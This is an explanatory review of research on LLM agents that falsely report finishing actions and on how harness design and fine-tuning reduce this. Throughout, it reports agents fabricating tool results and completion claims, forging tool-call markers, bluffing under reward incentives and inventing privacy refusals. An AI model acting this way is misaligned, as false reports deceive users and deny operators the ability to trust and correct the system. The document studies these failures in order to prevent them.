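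Prompting has a limited effect partly because a model told to report failures can report only those it notices. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026), an honesty prompt reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7% across four agents, but it did not help when the tool returned plausible but incomplete data.

In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) removed from a search index the passages needed to answer certain questions, so the search tool returned irrelevant text. On one set of 257 questions, Qwen3-8B declined to answer 15.2% of the time. A system-prompt instruction to answer "unknown" without supporting evidence raised this only to 19.5%. When the tool instead returned a short message that it had found no reliable results, the model declined 90.7% of the time. For Qwen3-32B, the three figures were 21.4%, 33.5% and 99.6%.

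Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model, responded in the opposite way. It declined 0.4% of the time by default, 21.4% with the instruction and 2.7% with the message from the tool. When it didn't decline, it often answered correctly from memory. A developer therefore can't assume that a prompt tuned on a large model will work as well on a small one.

### Instructions that misfire

An added instruction can also replace one false statement with another. In *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, Singh (2026) gave four models 12 business tools that returned a success status but empty, incomplete or malformed data. With a neutral prompt, the models blamed a nonexistent policy or other restriction in one of 396 usable replies. When Singh added standard safety wording, which told the models to protect user privacy and not to share confidential information, they did so in 15 of 380 (3.95%).

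In one case, a user asked for a patient's allergy history, and the agent tried to fetch the record, but the lookup failed for a technical reason. The agent then replied that it could not access medical records "due to privacy and security protocols". Such a reply misleads the user and can keep the operator from noticing that the tool is broken. Nine of the 15 invented refusals involved the medical-records tool, and the rest involved contracts, staff records and user profiles. The added wording mentions confidential information, so the models had some basis for caution.

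Llama 3.1 8B blamed a restriction in two of its 65 usable replies under the safety wording, so the effect was not stronger in the smallest model. Its larger problem was treating bad data as real, which Singh found in 74.6% of its replies under the neutral prompt, compared with 50.0% for Llama 3.3 70B. These rates are much higher than Sethi and Kenzhebayev's, partly because Singh's definition is broader. Singh counts "no transactions found" as a fabrication even when the tool returned a success status and an empty list, which in many real systems means there were no transactions. Singh also excluded 57 of Llama 3.1 8B's 120 runs because they ended in errors.

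Some models do not follow instructions about tools. *Qwen3 Fabricates Tool Results and Ignores Safety Contracts* reports an informal test with 6 to 14 trials per condition. Qwen3-32B was told never to use web search, but it called the search tool when asked for the population of Tokyo. In another trial it had no tools, but its reasoning mentioned a stock-price tool and it gave Apple's current share price as $193.67. In *The Reasoning Trap* (2025), prompts also had only a marginal effect on invented tools.

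*Mingbird* (2026) reports a test of an even smaller model, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 4 E2B, on 18 tasks that required it to produce files. Instructing the model to re-read the task and verify every required file made no detectable difference to its scores in comparisons between four harnesses. The scores measure finished work, not false claims, but another test shows how the two can be connected. The harness displayed only the end of a long log, with an instruction to save the full output to a file and read it there. The model did so on one task, but on another it did not follow the instruction and wrote three plausible error lines that were not in the log.

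Advice can even make an agent less likely to complete its task. *AgentFaultBench* (2026) compares paired runs with and without added advice on tasks where tools may fail. In 20 of 216 pairs with GPT-4o mini, a small model of undisclosed size, only the run without advice reached the correct end state. There were no pairs in which only the run with advice reached it.

Instructions about when to call a tool carry a similar risk. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) reports that an emphatic "MUST NOT call" rule reduced unnecessary calls but also discouraged necessary ones. Such a rule could increase false claims from an agent that already claims actions without attempting them. In a pilot test, Tang and colleagues gave their small models a working scheduler, and the models still failed to call it for 8.6% of the commitments that needed a scheduler call.

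Sethi and Kenzhebayev did not test the status line on this problem, because their harness forced the model to call the tool. The line's wording also refers only to retrieving a value. For the bookkeeping agent that says it has emailed Ana's invoice, a developer would need a different line, with separate options for an email that was sent, failed to send or was never attempted.

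## Does giving the model more information about what happened help?

A reply format that distinguishes sent emails from failed ones helps only if the model can tell which happened. Developers can give the model more information, such as error messages, a log of its actions or an updated view of the mailbox. This works well when the model had no way of knowing the outcome. It works less reliably when the model could already see the outcome, and it can backfire when the model wrote the added information itself.

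### Missing information and unused information

*When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026) reports a small test with an agent whose command had failed with an error message. When the researchers left the message in the conversation, the agent acted on it directly in all nine trials. When they hid it, the agent ran another command in all nine trials and got the same error.

A model can have information in its conversation without acting on it. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026), agents saw documentation for a command that "returns the complete solution to this task" in over 90% of attempts at AppWorld tasks, but used the command in fewer than 7%. The study looked at unexpected help rather than reports of failure, and some agents may have avoided the command because it looked like cheating.

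The right fix depends on whether the model lacked the information or had it and didn't use it. A developer can find out by reading the exact text the model received before it made the claim, or by running an experiment that varies only what the tool returns.

### What the harness can add

The harness could add four kinds of information to the bookkeeping agent's *context*, the text that the model receives with each request.

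| Addition | Example | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool result or error | "Saved to drafts" | The mail tool |
| Action log | "Calls to the mail tool: 0" | The harness |
| State before and after | "Emails to Ana in the sent folder: 0 before, 0 after" | The harness, after checking the mailbox |
| Summary of earlier steps | "Emailed Ana's invoice. Next: archive it." | Usually a language model |

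The harness can add a log or a description of the mailbox right after a tool's result or just before the model writes its final reply. If the agent never called the mail tool, there is no tool result, so only the log or the mailbox description can show that nothing happened.

Checking the mailbox takes an extra query. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes software that reads the state after an action and returns "true", "false" or "unknown". The check changes nothing, so the harness can safely repeat it. It needs "unknown" because some systems update slowly, and an email may have gone out before it appears in the sent folder. If the check returned "false" in that case, the agent could send Ana her invoice twice.

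A summary also removes information. The context has a limited size, so on long tasks many harnesses replace older messages with a summary. The agent then has only the summary as a record of those steps.

### Feedback on each step is not feedback on the goal

In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an agent learns more about its actions but not whether it has finished. They gave image-reading models 1,000 tasks in simulated houses, such as turning on a lamp. At each step, the agent saw a picture from its own viewpoint. It had to end the task by reporting a status such as "success", "fail", "on" or "closed".

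A program scored the end state and the report separately. An agent that turns on the lamp but then wanders until it runs out of steps gets credit for the goal and none for the report. An agent that reports "success" while the lamp is off has made a false report. An honest "fail" earns no credit on either score but does not count as a false report.

Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal about equally often, in 40.4% and 39.9% of runs. Doubao-Seed-1.8 also reported it correctly in 37.1% of runs, but InternVL3.5-38B did so in only 17.4%, mainly because it often kept moving and never filed a report. Claude Sonnet 4 instead made false reports in 69.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 65% to 88% of false claims of success came when the agent had made no measurable progress.

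Chen and colleagues then added two yes-or-no signals after each action. One showed whether the agent had reached for something too far away, and the other whether something had blocked its path. Neither showed whether the agent had reached the goal. The table gives the resulting changes in percentage points for the six open models in the main comparison and two closed ones.

| Model | Goal reached | Goal reached and correctly reported | False report | No report |
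|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-Embodied-7B | +3.0 | 0.0 | +0.6 | −7.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +11.3 | +12.1 | −0.1 | −15.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | +8.0 | +12.1 | +4.0 | −17.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | +2.6 | +3.0 | +1.5 | −8.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, reasoning version | +4.0 | +1.4 | +4.1 | −5.0 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | −0.6 | +1.5 | −4.0 | +0.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +13.9 | +13.0 | −9.2 | −4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2.7 | +0.9 | −23.0 | +8.5 |

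The signals helped most of these models reach more goals, but among the open models only InternVL made clearly fewer false reports. One reason false reports did not fall more is that more runs ended with a report, true or false. Qwen3.6-27B made about 0.49 false reports for every correctly reported success without the signals and 0.45 with them, so its reports became only slightly more trustworthy. Claude Sonnet 4 made far fewer false reports but hardly any more correct reports of success. Honest reports of failure, which the scores do not credit, may have replaced some of its false reports.

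Chen and colleagues withheld any signal that the goal had been reached, because a model given one could report correctly just by copying it. The developer of an office agent, however, wants the model to copy a correct confirmation. Their result is therefore a reason for caution about partial feedback, such as a mail server's reply that it has accepted a request, but it does not show how well a direct statement of the end state would work.

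### Stating the outcome plainly

In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) told agents the true state. They trained Qwen models of 1.7 and 3 billion parameters on household tasks described in text, and collected 100 cases in which a trained agent's reasoning did not reflect something it had just observed. To find out when the error arose, they stopped the agent at different points, asked a yes-or-no question such as "Is the key currently in the box?", and measured how strongly the model favoured each answer.

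Before the action, the agents leaned only slightly either way. After they had chosen the action but before they saw its result, they strongly favoured the wrong answer. The result moved them a little towards the right answer, but they still favoured the wrong one. In these cases, the agents predicted what their action would do and largely kept that prediction. The same process could lead a model to write "I have emailed the invoice" after an error from the mail tool, though Wang and colleagues did not study such claims.

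When the researchers added a plain description of the true state, the agents favoured the right answer and completed more tasks. A clearer statement of the outcome can therefore help even when the model already has the crucial observation. But all 100 cases were failures to use an observation, so they do not show how common the problem is.

Wang and colleagues also built a remedy that needs no outside source of truth. The agent predicts the result of its action, compares the prediction with what it observed, and updates its account of the situation. After the 1.7-billion-parameter model was fine-tuned to follow this routine, its success rate on unfamiliar tasks in one benchmark was 33.6%, compared with 20.1% after ordinary fine-tuning.

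### Do small models use what a tool returns?

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested whether models use a tool's result when it conflicts with what they probably learned in training. In 750 tasks from finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate, the tool returned a value different from one the model might plausibly remember. A faithful answer had to use the returned value.

| Model | Did not call the tool | Called it but ignored the result |
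|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.6% | 30.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24.2% | 11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.5% | 5.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 18.6% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 19.9% | 0.7% |

The larger model did better within each family, but Qwen2.5-7B ignored results less than half as often as Llama 3.1 70B, which is ten times larger. For most of these models, ignoring a result was much rarer than never calling the tool. In a separate run, glm-4-9b made no valid calls on these tasks, yet several of its answers cited a tool by name and gave plausible values. Those answers come close to false completion claims, and better tool results could not have prevented them.

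Soni could observe only the model's answer, so an ignored result does not prove that the model relied on memory. Finance had the highest rate of ignored results, perhaps because the models' training data contained many plausible share prices and company valuations.

*MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026) found that small models usually trust their tools, often too much. The researchers put 542 factual questions to five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, first without a tool and then with a tool result known to be right or wrong. When the model's own answer was wrong and the tool's was right, the four instruction-tuned models used the tool's answer 86.0% to 93.1% of the time. When the model was right and the tool was wrong, they kept their own answer only 6.5% to 17.1% of the time. Of 120 replies that repeated a wrong tool result, none mentioned that it conflicted with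 the model's own answer.

If a mail tool wrongly returns "sent", a small model will probably pass on the mistake. More information helps only if it is true, which is a reason to check the mailbox as well as the tool's message.

The wording of an error matters too. Qwen2.5-7B declined to answer 89% of the time when the tool returned "service unavailable", but only 43% after a timeout or a permission error. Llama 3.1 8B declined 88% of the time after "service unavailable" or a timeout, and 51% after a permission error. In Sethi and Kenzhebayev's test, Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never gave a dishonest reply after a timeout. The tasks differ, because a model can sometimes answer a general-knowledge question correctly from memory when the tool fails, but it can't get an invoice to Ana without the tool.

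### More text can make things worse

Small models did much worse with longer passages. Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, gave four models questions with Wikipedia passages, one of which contained the text of the correct answer. Pandey scored the questions each model could answer without the passages separately from those it could not.

| Model size | Correct with the passage, among questions it could not answer alone | Still correct with the passage, among questions it could answer alone |
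|---|---|---|
| 360 million | 0% | 0% (11 questions) |
| 1.5 billion | 10.0% | 43.0% |
| 3 billion | 12.8% | 54.4% |
| 7 billion | 14.6% | 58.4% |

The 7-billion-parameter model gave wrong answers to more than two fifths of the questions it had previously got right. Overall, the guaranteed passages raised its accuracy by about four percentage points, while passages from an ordinary search lowered it by about three. Most of the wrong answers had no meaningful overlap with the passage. Allowing the 3-billion-parameter model to ignore the passages made almost no difference.

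These figures probably understate what the models can do. Pandey required an exact match with the expected answer, and accepting longer or partly matching answers would raise the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 14.6% to about 21%. Some of the model's refusals may also have been reasonable, because a passage can contain the right name or date without answering the question, especially as half of the original questions required combining several facts. All four models also ran with heavily compressed weights, which may have lowered their scores.

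The contrast with Varlamov and colleagues suggests that small models handle a short value from a tool better than a passage they have to search. The two studies differ in too many ways to settle this, but Varlamov and colleagues also compared the two formats directly. When wrong values appeared in a retrieved passage instead of a tool result, Qwen2.5-7B repeated them 35 percentage points less often and Llama 3.1 8B 11 points less often. The other three models showed no clear change. For the bookkeeping agent, a one-line tool result such as "Email not sent: address rejected" would probably work better than a page of server logs.

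### When the model writes the record

In a design called Reflexion, a model that fails a task writes a short note explaining what went wrong, and the harness adds it to the context for the next attempt. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) examined logs of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model of undisclosed size, doing simulated household tasks. In 16 tasks, the agent kept writing nearly the same note after each failure. None of the 121 notes named the object that the task was about.

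In one of these tasks, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine. All 14 of its notes were about a tomato and a microwave. The harness repeated the correct instruction at the start of every attempt, but the agent kept following its notes.

Dixit and colleagues then used a program to search the log for evidence of failure, specifically actions that got the response "Nothing happens" and actions that the agent kept repeating. The program added these actions to the prompt for the next note. The share of notes that named the correct object rose from 0% to 86%. Part of this rise may have occurred because the new prompt also restated the task, including the object's name.

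Better notes did little to help the agent complete the tasks. With the extracted evidence, it solved three of the 16 within ten attempts. With its notes deleted, it solved two, each on the first attempt, compared with seven and eight attempts in the original logs. GPT-4o mini named the right object in every note without the new prompt, but it also solved only two. A model may have accurate information about the task and what went wrong and still be unable to do it. In that case, the information can at most help it report the failure honestly.

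Summaries of earlier steps carry a similar risk. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) studied the summaries that GPT-5.6 Luna, a closed model, wrote during long AppWorld tasks. Another model checked whether each entry had a source in a tool's output or an earlier summary. It found no source for 3.4% of the entries that recorded exact names and numbers, and for 67.7% of the to-do items. The checking model tended to miss sources, so the true shares are probably lower.

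In 29 of the 35 failed runs that Min and Chen analysed, the mistaken action followed an entry in a summary, and tool outputs supported only four of those entries. One user asked the agent to send a friend some film titles "as per their request". The summary shortened this to an instruction to send the film list, and the agent sent every title, including ones the friend had not asked for. Deleting unsupported entries from the summaries made the agents more reliable. If a summary wrongly records that Ana's invoice has gone out, the agent may repeat the claim long after the original evidence has left its context.

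A safeguard can fail in the same way in software development. TechNewsWorld's *The Safety Feature That Taught an LLM to Lie*, an article by company founder Avi Cavale, describes a coding agent that began making false claims in long sessions. It replied, "Done — issue #377 is now closed", although it had called no tool and the issue was still open. It did the work correctly in short or fresh sessions.

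The developers suspected that the compressed history no longer showed which actions had really happened, so they added a text marker to each summarised turn, listing the tools the agent had called. The model then began to write these markers itself without calling the tools. The harness saved its replies in memory, so the model had false markers as well as real ones to copy. The model picked up this behaviour without any change to its weights, since language models readily continue patterns in their context.

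This is a single report that names no model, gives no counts and describes no comparison with the markers removed. The false claims began before the developers added the markers, so the markers cannot be the original cause. A code change on GitHub, *fix: add anti-imitation instruction to recall tool description*, briefly describes a similar case in which a model sometimes wrote text resembling earlier markers for a memory lookup instead of calling the lookup tool.

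Even so, the case illustrates that a record the model can write is weaker evidence than one that only the harness can write. The model could have written a line such as "mail tool called" in an agent's reply, but if that line appears in a log the model cannot edit, the harness recorded a call. A developer can keep the log outside the conversation, copy entries from it into the context when needed, and remove any imitation markers from the model's replies before saving them. Signed receipts can also make forged records detectable. But even a genuine record of a call doesn't show that the email went to the right Ana, so the harness still has to check the sent folder.

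## Can fine-tuning teach a small model to report truthfully?

A model can misreport an action even when its context contains an accurate record, and a developer who has the weights can try to correct this by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning has greatly reduced invented tool calls in models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, sometimes with no loss of ability. There is much less evidence that it makes models report finished actions truthfully, and some common kinds of training make them invent more.

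Developers mainly fine-tune a model by giving it good examples to imitate, showing it pairs of better and worse replies, or rewarding the good replies it writes itself.

### Training on examples

In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to predict the agent's part of a finished transcript, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. If the model gives the next token in the example a probability p, the loss for that token is −log p, which is larger when p is smaller. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this loss. For the bookkeeping agent, an example might contain the request to email Ana, the tool call, the result "address rejected" and the reply "I could not send the invoice because the mail server rejected Ana's address." The developer leaves the tool's result out of the loss so that the model learns to read results without learning to write them.

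Such examples are most useful if the calls in them really ran. When a language model invents a user request first and then the calls to satisfy it, the calls are often impossible. *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents* (Ouajdi, Papotti and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that runs the calls before writing the request. A language model drafts an abstract plan, such as finding a company, fetching its accounts and calculating its growth. A search program fills in tools whose inputs and outputs fit together. The software then runs the calls with real values and discards any run that fails. Finally, a language model writes a request that the run would satisfy, with a reference answer. Of 3,203 candidate runs, 80.8% were valid.

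The researchers trained two Qwen3.5 models on 1,000 of these examples and tested them on 200 tasks. "Reasoning on" means the model writes out its thinking before it acts.

| Model | Failed tool calls | Runs with a final answer | Reference numbers matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, reasoning off | 18.9% | 21.0% | 2.1% |
| 4B, reasoning on | 6.1% | 41.0% | 5.5% |
| 4B, reasoning on, fine-tuned | 0.2% | 59.5% | 9.8% |
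| 9B, reasoning off | 19.6% | 25.0% | 2.2% |
| 9B, reasoning on | 0.1% | 53.5% | 5.9% |
| 9B, reasoning on, fine-tuned | 0.1% | 86.0% | 8.3% |

In the 9-billion-parameter model, nearly all of the gain in reliable execution came from switching reasoning on, which needs no training. Fine-tuning then cut the average number of calls from 5.5 to 4.0 and made the model far more likely to finish with an answer. These fine-tuning results come from training that excluded the reasoning text from the loss. When the researchers included it, the 9B model gave a final answer in only 17.5% of runs, possibly because another model had written the reasoning afterwards to justify calls it had been given.

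Fine-tuning raised the 9B model's share of runs with an answer by 32.5 percentage points, but its share of matching numbers (last column) by only 2.4. Numbers had to appear in the same order as in the reference answer to match, so some unmatched answers may have been right. But the study did not check whether the answers agreed with what the tools returned. The training data also came only from successful runs, so it included no honest reports of failure. A developer who wants truthful reports would have to keep some failed runs and write honest endings for them.

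### Training on comparisons

*Preference training* shows the model two replies to the same conversation and teaches it to favour one. The first pair below discourages false claims of completion, and the second discourages false reports of failure. Without the second, the model might learn to report failure every time.

| Tool result | Preferred reply | Rejected reply |
|---|---|---|
| "Address rejected" | "I could not send the invoice. The mail server rejected Ana's address." | "I have emailed the invoice to Ana." |
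| "Sent" | "I have emailed the invoice to Ana." | "I could not send the invoice." |

The most common version is direct preference optimization, or DPO. For a conversation x, a preferred reply y⁺ and a rejected reply y⁻, its loss is:

loss = −log σ( β × [ (log p(y⁺|x) − log p(y⁻|x)) − (log p₀(y⁺|x) − log p₀(y⁻|x)) ] )

Here p is the probability that the model in training gives to a reply, and p₀ is the probability given by a copy frozen before training. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply the loss responds to the bracket. The bracket measures how much more the model favours the preferred reply than it did at the start. Before training it is zero, so the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training raises the bracket to 10, the loss falls to about 0.31.

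### Training with rewards

In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own replies and a grader scores them. A widely used version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several replies to the same request and subtracts the group's average score from each reply's score. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the replies that scored above average and less likely to produce those that scored below. Whether the model learns honesty therefore depends on how the grader scores an honest reply compared with a false one.

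Suppose Ana's email has failed, and the agent can either admit this for a reward of 0 or claim success. The false claim gets past the grader with probability q and earns 1. Otherwise, the grader catches it and imposes a penalty c. The expected reward for the false claim is q − (1 − q)c, so honesty has the higher expected reward only when c is greater than q/(1 − q). The penalty must exceed about 0.43 if 30% of false claims pass, 1 if half pass, and 9 if 90% pass. Without a penalty, a false claim has a higher expected reward than honesty whenever it has any chance of passing.

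The developer could instead give a reward of a for an honest failure report. With no penalty and q at 0.3, a would have to exceed 0.3. But a high reward for reporting failure weakens the incentive to attempt the task. If the agent can complete a task with probability s, trying and then reporting honestly earns s(1 − a) more than giving up at once. For a small model that completes 20% of its tasks, trying adds 0.14 to the reward when a is 0.3, but only 0.02 when a is 0.9.

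The same incentives arise when models answer factual questions. According to *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), the standard reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or an admission of uncertainty, so guessing never earns less than admitting uncertainty. Qwen3-8B rarely abstained at first. After training with a reward that also gave 1 for admitting uncertainty, it abstained on 55.2% of the questions in one test and 27.5% in another. It could have earned the full reward by abstaining every time. The paper suggests it did not because keeping the answers it was confident about required less change to its behaviour.

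*TruthRL* (2025) scores an abstention 0 and a false answer −1. During training, the model abstained less often in groups of replies that also contained a correct answer, as the developer would want. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

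*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) examined models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters near the point where honesty stops earning more reward than bluffing. In one task, the model reads a Python function and says whether it is correct. The answer "correct" always earns a reward b, because the grader never checks it. The answer "buggy" must come with an input that makes the function fail, and earns r only if that input works. Penalties can't deter the model from calling a buggy function "correct", because the grader never catches the bluff, so honesty has to earn more. If the model finds a working input with probability p, honesty earns more on average when p × r is greater than b. For a 3-billion-parameter coding model with a p of 0.735, r had to be more than 1.36 times b.

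The rule predicted the results well. In seven set-ups, which also covered logic puzzles and school mathematics, the model never ended up bluffing almost every time in runs above the threshold, but it usually did in runs well below it. However, when the reward for answering "buggy" was three times the break-even level, two coding models recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct. An agent rewarded too much for admitting failure might similarly start to report failures that never happened.

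The timing of the rewards mattered too. One 3-billion-parameter model fell to between 4% and 15% honesty on logic puzzles when the reward was slightly below the threshold from the start of training, and it had recovered to at most 47% after 160 training steps. When Bottman and Oblomkov started with a high reward, so that the model got better at the honest answer, and then cut the reward to the same level, the model remained at least 67% honest. On easier puzzles, they also found that a simple classifier could still read the right answer from the internal activations of a model that had learned to bluff, so its false answers came from a trained habit rather than a loss of that information.

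### When training for skill increases invention

A reward can also affect a model's behavior in situations that the reward does not cover. *The Reasoning Trap* tests what models do when they lack the tool they need. It has two tests, each with one question for each of 296 tools. In the no-tool test, the user asks the model to use a named tool, but the model has no tools. In the distractor test, the model has only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a weather question. In both tests, the model should say that it cannot do what the user wants.

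When the user asked for a restaurant's address, Qwen2.5-7B falsely claimed that it had used the tool and found the restaurant at "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA". Besides false completion claims like this one, the judge model counted replies that only tried to call a missing tool, which a harness would reject, or that answered directly without using a tool. The rates below therefore cover invented tool use in general.

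| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Invented, no-tool test | Invented, distractor test | Reward on tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained to act directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained to think, then act | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| Think-then-act, plus an instruction | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| Think-then-act, plus DPO | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

The second and third versions were trained with GRPO on the same tasks with the same reward, and differed only in whether the model had to write out its thinking before calling a tool. *The Reasoning Trap* concludes that the thinking step is the factor most closely tied to the increase. However, reward rose by only 0.06 for the model that acted directly, compared with 0.23 for the one that thought first, so the thinking model's larger increase may partly reflect more successful training. Per unit of reward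 gained, the rate in the no-tool test still rose about twice as much when the model had to think first.

A general decline in instruction-following does not explain the increase. The think-then-act model scored only 2.6 and 1.4 points lower on two instruction-following tests, and it improved from 13.6% to 23.5% on a test of multi-turn tool use.

The researchers saw the same problem even after training on school mathematics, which involved no tools. As Qwen2.5-7B got better at the problems, it invented tools more often in both tests, though the paper shows the increase only in a graph. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) attributes this to the reward, which the model receives for a matching number but never for declining to answer. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) supports that explanation. It reports that reinforcement learning made models less likely to refuse unanswerable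 questions, and that adding unanswerable maths problems to the training data reduced this effect.

*The Reasoning Trap* also looks for a cause inside the network. After the maths training, the model's activations had changed little on maths problems but considerably on questions about tools. After the tool training, they had changed by similar amounts on both, so the change in activations alone does not explain the invention.

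Turning on reasoning in an existing model had a smaller effect. In the no-tool test, the rate rose from 4.1% to 5.4% for Qwen3-8B, or about four more replies, and from 5.1% to 8.8% for Qwen3-32B. In the distractor test, it rose from 36.2% to 56.8% for the 8B model and from 46.6% to 50.7% for the 32B. Even with reasoning on, Qwen3-8B invented far fewer tools in the no-tool test than the older Qwen2.5-7B had before its extra training.

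Ouajdi and colleagues found the opposite effect. Reasoning reduced calls to nonexistent tools from 18.1% to 3.2% of all calls for the 4B model and from 17.3% to 0.1% for the 9B model. Their tasks always came with suitable tools, which probably explains the difference. Reasoning may help a model choose among suitable tools but encourage it to make one up when there are none. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* that reasoning also helped two Qwen3 models when tools returned faulty data.

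### Does honesty have to cost ability?

The last two rows of the table above show two attempts to repair the think-then-act model. Telling the model to use only the tools provided in the prompt barely helped. DPO helped much more, using training pairs that favoured an honest admission when the necessary tool was missing and a correct call when it was available. But DPO also lowered the reward from 0.45 to 0.34, losing about half the gain from earlier training. The paper concludes that reducing this kind of hallucination "unavoidably degrades utility".

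The data do not support "unavoidably", because they come from one instruction and one DPO recipe applied to one 7-billion-parameter model. The paper lists other, untested methods, including different rewards. The repaired model invented tools more often than the original but was still better at tool tasks, where the original scored 0.22. Across the versions in the table, a higher reward always came with more invention, which is a real trade-off in this experiment, but other training has avoided it.

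In *When2Call*, Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025) trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to choose between calling a tool, asking the user for missing information and saying that they cannot help. The researchers started with ordinary tool-use training, then tried adding either examples of the right choice or preference pairs.

| Model and training | Invented a tool when none was offered | Correct calls when a tool fitted | Correctly made no call when no tool fitted |
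|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, ordinary | 16% | 57.9% | 41.1% |
| 4B, with examples | 4.3% | 51.7% | 67.5% |
| 4B, with preference pairs | 1.9% | 54.0% | 77.4% |
| 8B, ordinary | 19% | 62.2% | 36.3% |
| 8B, with examples | 7.0% | 57.5% | 61.0% |
| 8B, with preference pairs | 1.2% | 62.5% | 78.1% |

Training on examples alone made both models too cautious, so they missed tool calls they should have made. Training with preference pairs eliminated this problem in the 8B model and reduced it in the 4B model. Half of the preference data taught tool use by pairing a correct call with one that had missing or wrong arguments, which probably preserved the models' ability to use tools.

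The first column measures which of four prewritten replies a model gave the highest probability, so it does not show what the model would write. When the 8B model wrote its own replies, preference training still raised its overall score for choosing the right kind of response from 34.8 to 66.1 out of 100. These results show that a small model can learn to decline without becoming worse at using tools. They do not show that the damage in *The Reasoning Trap* is easy to undo, because neither model had been through think-then-act training.

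*Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result with a method called Relign, which gives the model two extra actions, "change tools" and "talk to user", for cases where no available call would be right. The researchers first fine-tuned models on 10,000 examples, including 3,000 in which they had swapped the tools for unsuitable ones and another 3,000 in which they had removed information the call needed. They then sampled ten replies at each step, had GPT-4o sort them, and ran DPO on pairs that ranked a correct call above either of those two actions, and either action above a faulty call.

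The models were tested on 958 tasks, nearly two thirds of which had unsuitable tools or missing information. Faulty tool calls include invented tools, invented arguments and pointless repeats. Reliable completion leaves out tasks whose result depended on a faulty call.

| Training | Faulty calls, Llama 3.1 8B | Reliable completion, Llama 3.1 8B | Faulty calls, Qwen2.5-7B | Reliable completion, Qwen2.5-7B |
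|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool training | 50.8% | 65.3% | 49.2% | 65.1% |
| With deferring examples | 23.4% | 69.6% | 25.7% | 67.5% |
| With DPO only | 46.1% | 66.3% | 45.4% | 67.9% |
| Relign (both steps) | 14.6% | 77.2% | 17.6% | 73.0% |

DPO alone did little, perhaps because a model that has never learned to defer rarely produces a deferring reply for the training to favour. Increasing the number of standard training examples from 1,000 to 5,000 raised Llama's completion rate but not its honesty. Xu, Zhu and colleagues suggest that those examples contained too few failures. GPT-4o judged both the training replies and the test results, so some of Relign's improvement may reflect GPT-4o's preferences.

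The benefit carried over to three sets of programming interfaces that were not in the training data. Relign reduced Llama's faulty calls on them by 26% to 59%, and correct calls became slightly more common. This test was easier than the main one, because the rate of faulty calls started at only about 8% to 12%.

### From better calls to truthful reports

Fewer faulty calls do not necessarily mean more honest reports. In a rough comparison based on the Relign results, training reduced Llama's faulty calls by 71%, but the share of tasks that passed as complete although the result depended on a faulty call fell by only 39%, from 17.3% to 10.5%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the reductions were 64% and 25%.

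*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) comes closer to training against false claims about actions. In one scenario, an agent that owed a customer a card refund issued it and made no false claim after supervised training on honest outcomes. Across eight domains, however, the rate of deception fell only from 21% to between 17% and 18% after supervised or preference training for honesty. For preference training, the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 20 percentage points to a rise of 12, so the training may have had no effect. The test situations were new to the model, but this does not show that the training would work with unfamiliar tools.

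OpenAI has tried rewarding honesty directly in large models. According to Smyth and colleagues, the company traced its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that only looked successful. It then trained the model on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. Three GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still claimed to have done a complete review in 48.4% of the runs where they had left files unread.

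The training may still have achieved its purpose, because admitting that a task is impossible differs from admitting that a tedious but possible task is unfinished. Smyth and colleagues point out that if a model always finishes the work it reports during training, the reward cannot teach it to distinguish doing the work from claiming to have done it. The bookkeeping agent's training tasks would therefore need to include long batches of invoices that it is likely to leave half done, as well as emails that bounce.

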